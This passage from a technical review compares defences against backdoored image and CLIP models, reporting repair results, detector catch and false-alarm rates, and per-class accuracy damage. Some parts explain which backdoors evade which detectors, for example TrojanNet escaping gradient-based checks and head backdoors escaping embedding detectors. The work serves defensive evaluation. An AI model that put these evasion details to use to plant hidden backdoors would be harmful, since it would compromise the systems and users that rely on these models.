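How well a defence works also depends on the victim model's architecture. On a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, RNP left BadNets with an attack success rate of 100%, while fine-pruning reduced it to 58.88%. ANP reduced it to 4.40% but left clean accuracy at 15.44%, too low for the model to be useful.

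### What average accuracy hides

Even a repair with a small average loss can ruin one class. Song, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation*, measured each class's accuracy before and after repair. If one of $C$ equally large classes loses $\delta$ points and the others stay the same, overall accuracy changes by only

$$-\frac{\delta}{C}$$

On CIFAR-100, a 50-point drop in accuracy on one class lowers the average by half a point, and gains in other classes can offset this.

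The next table gives their results for BadNets. Besides the repairs above, it includes I-BAU, which trains the model against perturbations that it computes during the repair, and D3, which moves the weights away from their backdoored values while preserving accuracy. Each cell gives clean accuracy and ASR in per cent, then the largest loss in any one class in percentage points:

| Repair | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | GTSRB |
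|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.96 / 94.51 / – | 66.39 / 88.93 / – | 97.51 / 94.81 / – |
| Fine-tuning | 90.40 / 3.00 / 2.60 | 65.81 / 1.81 / 13.67 | 97.98 / 1.92 / 7.52 |
| Fine-pruning | 90.96 / 2.23 / 1.57 | 65.84 / 3.74 / 16.00 | 98.45 / 0.00 / 10.74 |
| ANP | 89.76 / 5.07 / 15.53 | 64.48 / 5.73 / 52.00 | 97.18 / 3.37 / 7.12 |
| I-BAU | 88.68 / 3.57 / 9.23 | 61.79 / 0.77 / 29.00 | 96.50 / 0.01 / 29.44 |
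| D3 | 90.35 / 0.64 / 3.77 | 58.67 / 2.06 / 29.67 | 97.95 / 0.01 / 17.22 |

ANP lowered average accuracy on CIFAR-100 by 1.91 points, but it lowered accuracy on one class by 52 points. In all three repeats, that class was the attacker's target. A likely reason is that ANP prunes neurons that push images towards the target label, and the model needs some of them to recognise real members of that class. But in 36 of the 48 combinations of dataset, attack and repair, the target class was never the worst affected, and different repairs tended to damage different classes, so checking one suspicious class isn't enough to protect accuracy.

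Fine-pruning seems far better in Song and colleagues' tests than in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, where it left BadNets with an ASR of 100% on two of the same datasets. Part of the difference comes from how Song and colleagues chose their repaired models. They saved several versions from each repair, kept those with an ASR of at most 10%, and picked the most accurate. This is reasonable for studying how successful repairs affect accuracy, but the low ASRs are partly a result of this selection, which a real defender couldn't make without knowing the trigger.

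A low attack success rate after repair may not last. Song and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which suppressed backdoors came back quickly or stayed dormant in the model and could be reactivated.

### Comparing TrojanNet with the declared architecture

Neural Cleanse and NeuronInspect failed to detect TrojanNet, which adds a small trigger detector to an unchanged model. In Tang and colleagues' test, the attacked model's anomaly index was close to a clean model's, and the patches reconstructed for its target classes were as large as those for clean classes. Both methods rely on gradients, and the added detector contributes very little to the gradients on ordinary images.

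Comparing the file's architecture with the declared one exposes the extra branch without relying on gradients. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, calls this check relatively straightforward, because most models follow well-known published designs and a supplier would have to justify any deviation. The programme therefore excluded architectural backdoors and concentrated on those hidden in weights. *Baseline Pruning-Based Approach to Trojan Detection in Neural Networks* (2021) already included a comparison of model files and architecture graphs with a reference model.

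*A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes a cruder test, which treats a model as suspect if it is more complex than its task requires. This test would probably miss TrojanNet because the added detector is so small. A layer-by-layer comparison would still find the detector, and deleting it restores the original classifier exactly, without fine-tuning. No repair of a BadNets model is guaranteed to achieve such an exact restoration.

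Tang and colleagues also sketched a detector. For each neuron, it computes the smallest image pattern that activates the neuron strongly, which should be tiny if the neuron serves a backdoor. In a preliminary test on a TrojanNet neuron, the pattern appeared at the trigger's location.

### Output layers, prompts and image encoders

If the backdoor is in a prompt or a new output layer, the frozen model contains nothing to repair. The user has to test the complete system or replace the added part. The same problem affects methods that screen images while the model is in use.

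Some of these methods examine the predicted label. STRIP perturbs an image several times and flags it if the label is unusually stable, because a trigger often outweighs changes to the rest of the picture. TeCo degrades the image in various ways and checks whether the label changes consistently, while SCALE-UP checks how the label responds when the pixel values are multiplied. Other methods examine embeddings, such as BackdoorIDS, by Huang and colleagues, which hides more and more of the image. A clean image's embedding changes gradually, but the embedding of a triggered image barely changes until enough of the trigger is hidden, then changes abruptly.

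DetectViT, also by Huang and colleagues, examines the attention heads of a vision transformer. On clean images, different heads usually attend to different areas. A visible patch can draw nearly all of them to the same place, while a faint overlay affects some heads much more than others. The method computes two scores from each head's attention pattern $a^{l,h}$ in layer $l$:

$$S_{\text{cons}} = \max_l \; \underset{h<h'}{\mathrm{mean}}\; \cos\big(a^{l,h}, a^{l,h'}\big), \qquad S_{\text{var}} = \max_l \; \mathrm{Var}_h\big(\mathrm{entropy}(a^{l,h})\big)$$

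The defence flags an image if either of its two scores, $S_{\text{cons}}$ or $S_{\text{var}}$, is more than three standard deviations above that score's average on 128 unrelated clean images. Used alone, $S_{\text{cons}}$ caught every image with a BadCLIP patch but none with the overlay used by another attack, BadVision, while $S_{\text{var}}$ caught 96% of those overlays.

The table compares five detectors on three attacks. BadViT and BadCLIP (the version by Liang, Zhu and colleagues) put the backdoor in the image encoder, and TrojViT puts it in the classification head. Each cell gives the share of triggered images that the detector caught, then the share of clean images that it flagged by mistake, in per cent:

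| Detector | What it examines | BadViT | TrojViT | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TeCo | Labels | 77.95 / 61.86 | 55.00 / 51.76 | 99.20 / 39.52 |
| SCALE-UP | Labels | 88.65 / 30.66 | 85.00 / 41.98 | 91.84 / 65.03 |
| DeDe | Embeddings | 63.97 / 23.29 | 50.20 / 25.80 | 55.12 / 27.97 |
| BackdoorIDS | Embeddings | 80.79 / 9.73 | 5.00 / 10.84 | 93.24 / 16.88 |
| DetectViT | Attention | 100 / 1.58 | 90.80 / 5.94 | 100 / 0.17 |

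BackdoorIDS flagged only 5% of TrojViT's triggered images, a smaller share than it flagged among clean ones. The head assigns labels from the embedding, so it can give the attacker's label to an embedding that looks normal. A poisoned output layer like the one in Guo and colleagues' "Reprogram" baseline should be hard to detect for the same reason, although these tests did not include it.

False alarms also make some detectors impractical. In its original tests against BadCLIP on a ViT, BackdoorIDS caught 95.84% of triggered images and flagged 25.76% of clean ones. At those rates, if 5% of images carried the trigger, it would raise about 48 correct alarms and 245 false ones per 1,000 images. If each false alarm counts as an error, BackdoorIDS reduced clean accuracy from 61.39% to 46.92%, while reducing the ASR from 99.99% to 4.12%.

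DetectViT does much better on this measure, but its false alarm rate depends on the calibration images. The three-standard-deviation rule should give a false alarm rate of about 0.15% per score. When food photographs were used for calibration, the rate was 8.52% for BadCLIP and 11.81% for TrojViT. The main tests leave out plain BadNets, and the closest substitute is BadViT's optimised patch.

### BadNets and newer attacks on CLIP

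Chen and colleagues compared defences for CLIP against old and new attacks. Their method, CASCADE, removes poisoned image-caption pairs from the training data. It predicts a caption embedding from each image and looks for pairs whose actual caption differs from the prediction. It then compares uncertain pairs with the most suspicious ones, because false captions for the same target class resemble one another.

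The other defences in the table change how CLIP trains or repair the model afterwards. CleanCLIP, for instance, fine-tunes it on clean pairs. The figures are clean accuracy and ASR on ImageNet-1k, in per cent, for a ResNet-50 image encoder:

| Defence | BadNets | "Trojan" | BadCLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.69 / 100 | 59.74 / 93.11 | 58.60 / 98.85 |
| CleanCLIP | 53.72 / 17.13 | 54.95 / 21.16 | 53.98 / 89.60 |
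| RoCLIP | 40.37 / 2.36 | 43.78 / 5.64 | 49.18 / 47.20 |
| InverTune | 57.52 / 0.02 | 55.57 / 0.10 | 56.52 / 0.49 |
| CASCADE | 59.21 / 0.00 | 58.99 / 0.00 | 57.41 / 0.26 |

CASCADE has the best scores but needs the training pairs, so it can't help someone who has only a downloaded model. To catch every BadNets pair, it would also have to flag 3.54% of the clean ones. In a dataset of 3 million pairs with 0.5% poisoned, that means discarding about 106,000 clean pairs to remove 15,000 poisoned ones.

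### Does beating an old baseline prove much?

On CLIP, CleanCLIP reduced the ASR of BadNets from 100% to 17.13%, but that of BadCLIP only from 98.85% to 89.60%. BadCLIP was designed to survive fine-tuning on clean data, which is how CleanCLIP works. Testing only on older attacks, such as BadNets and "Trojan", would therefore have greatly overestimated CleanCLIP's effectiveness.

Among ordinary classifiers, backdoors from older attacks were often harder to remove than those from newer ones. Iwahana and colleagues tested three attacks from 2017 and 2018 (BadNets, "Trojan" and Blended) and three from 2020 and 2021 (WaNet, Input-Aware and LIRA). On CIFAR-10 with an 18-layer ResNet, seven of the nine repairs left a lower average attack success rate for the newer group. Fine-pruning left an average of 38.7% for the older attacks and 0.5% for the newer ones. Designers of newer attacks often aim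 for triggers that people don't notice, which doesn't necessarily make the backdoor hard to remove.

A defence that works against one attack can fail against another. On the same network and dataset, RNP reduced the attack success rate to 6.90% for BadNets and 1.27% for Input-Aware, but left it at 87.78% for WaNet and 90.98% for LIRA. A defence may also fail against the same attack on another dataset. FT-SAM cut BadNets' success rate to 2.78% on CIFAR-10 but left it at 100% on GTSRB.

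BadNets is still a useful test, mainly because a defence that fails on it fails on one of the simplest attacks. Success against BadNets is weaker evidence that a defence works in general. Wu and colleagues describe an arms race in which new attacks quickly break the assumptions behind new defences. A convincing evaluation would include attacks that violate the defence's assumptions. For example, it would test a detector that examines embeddings against a backdoor in the output layer.
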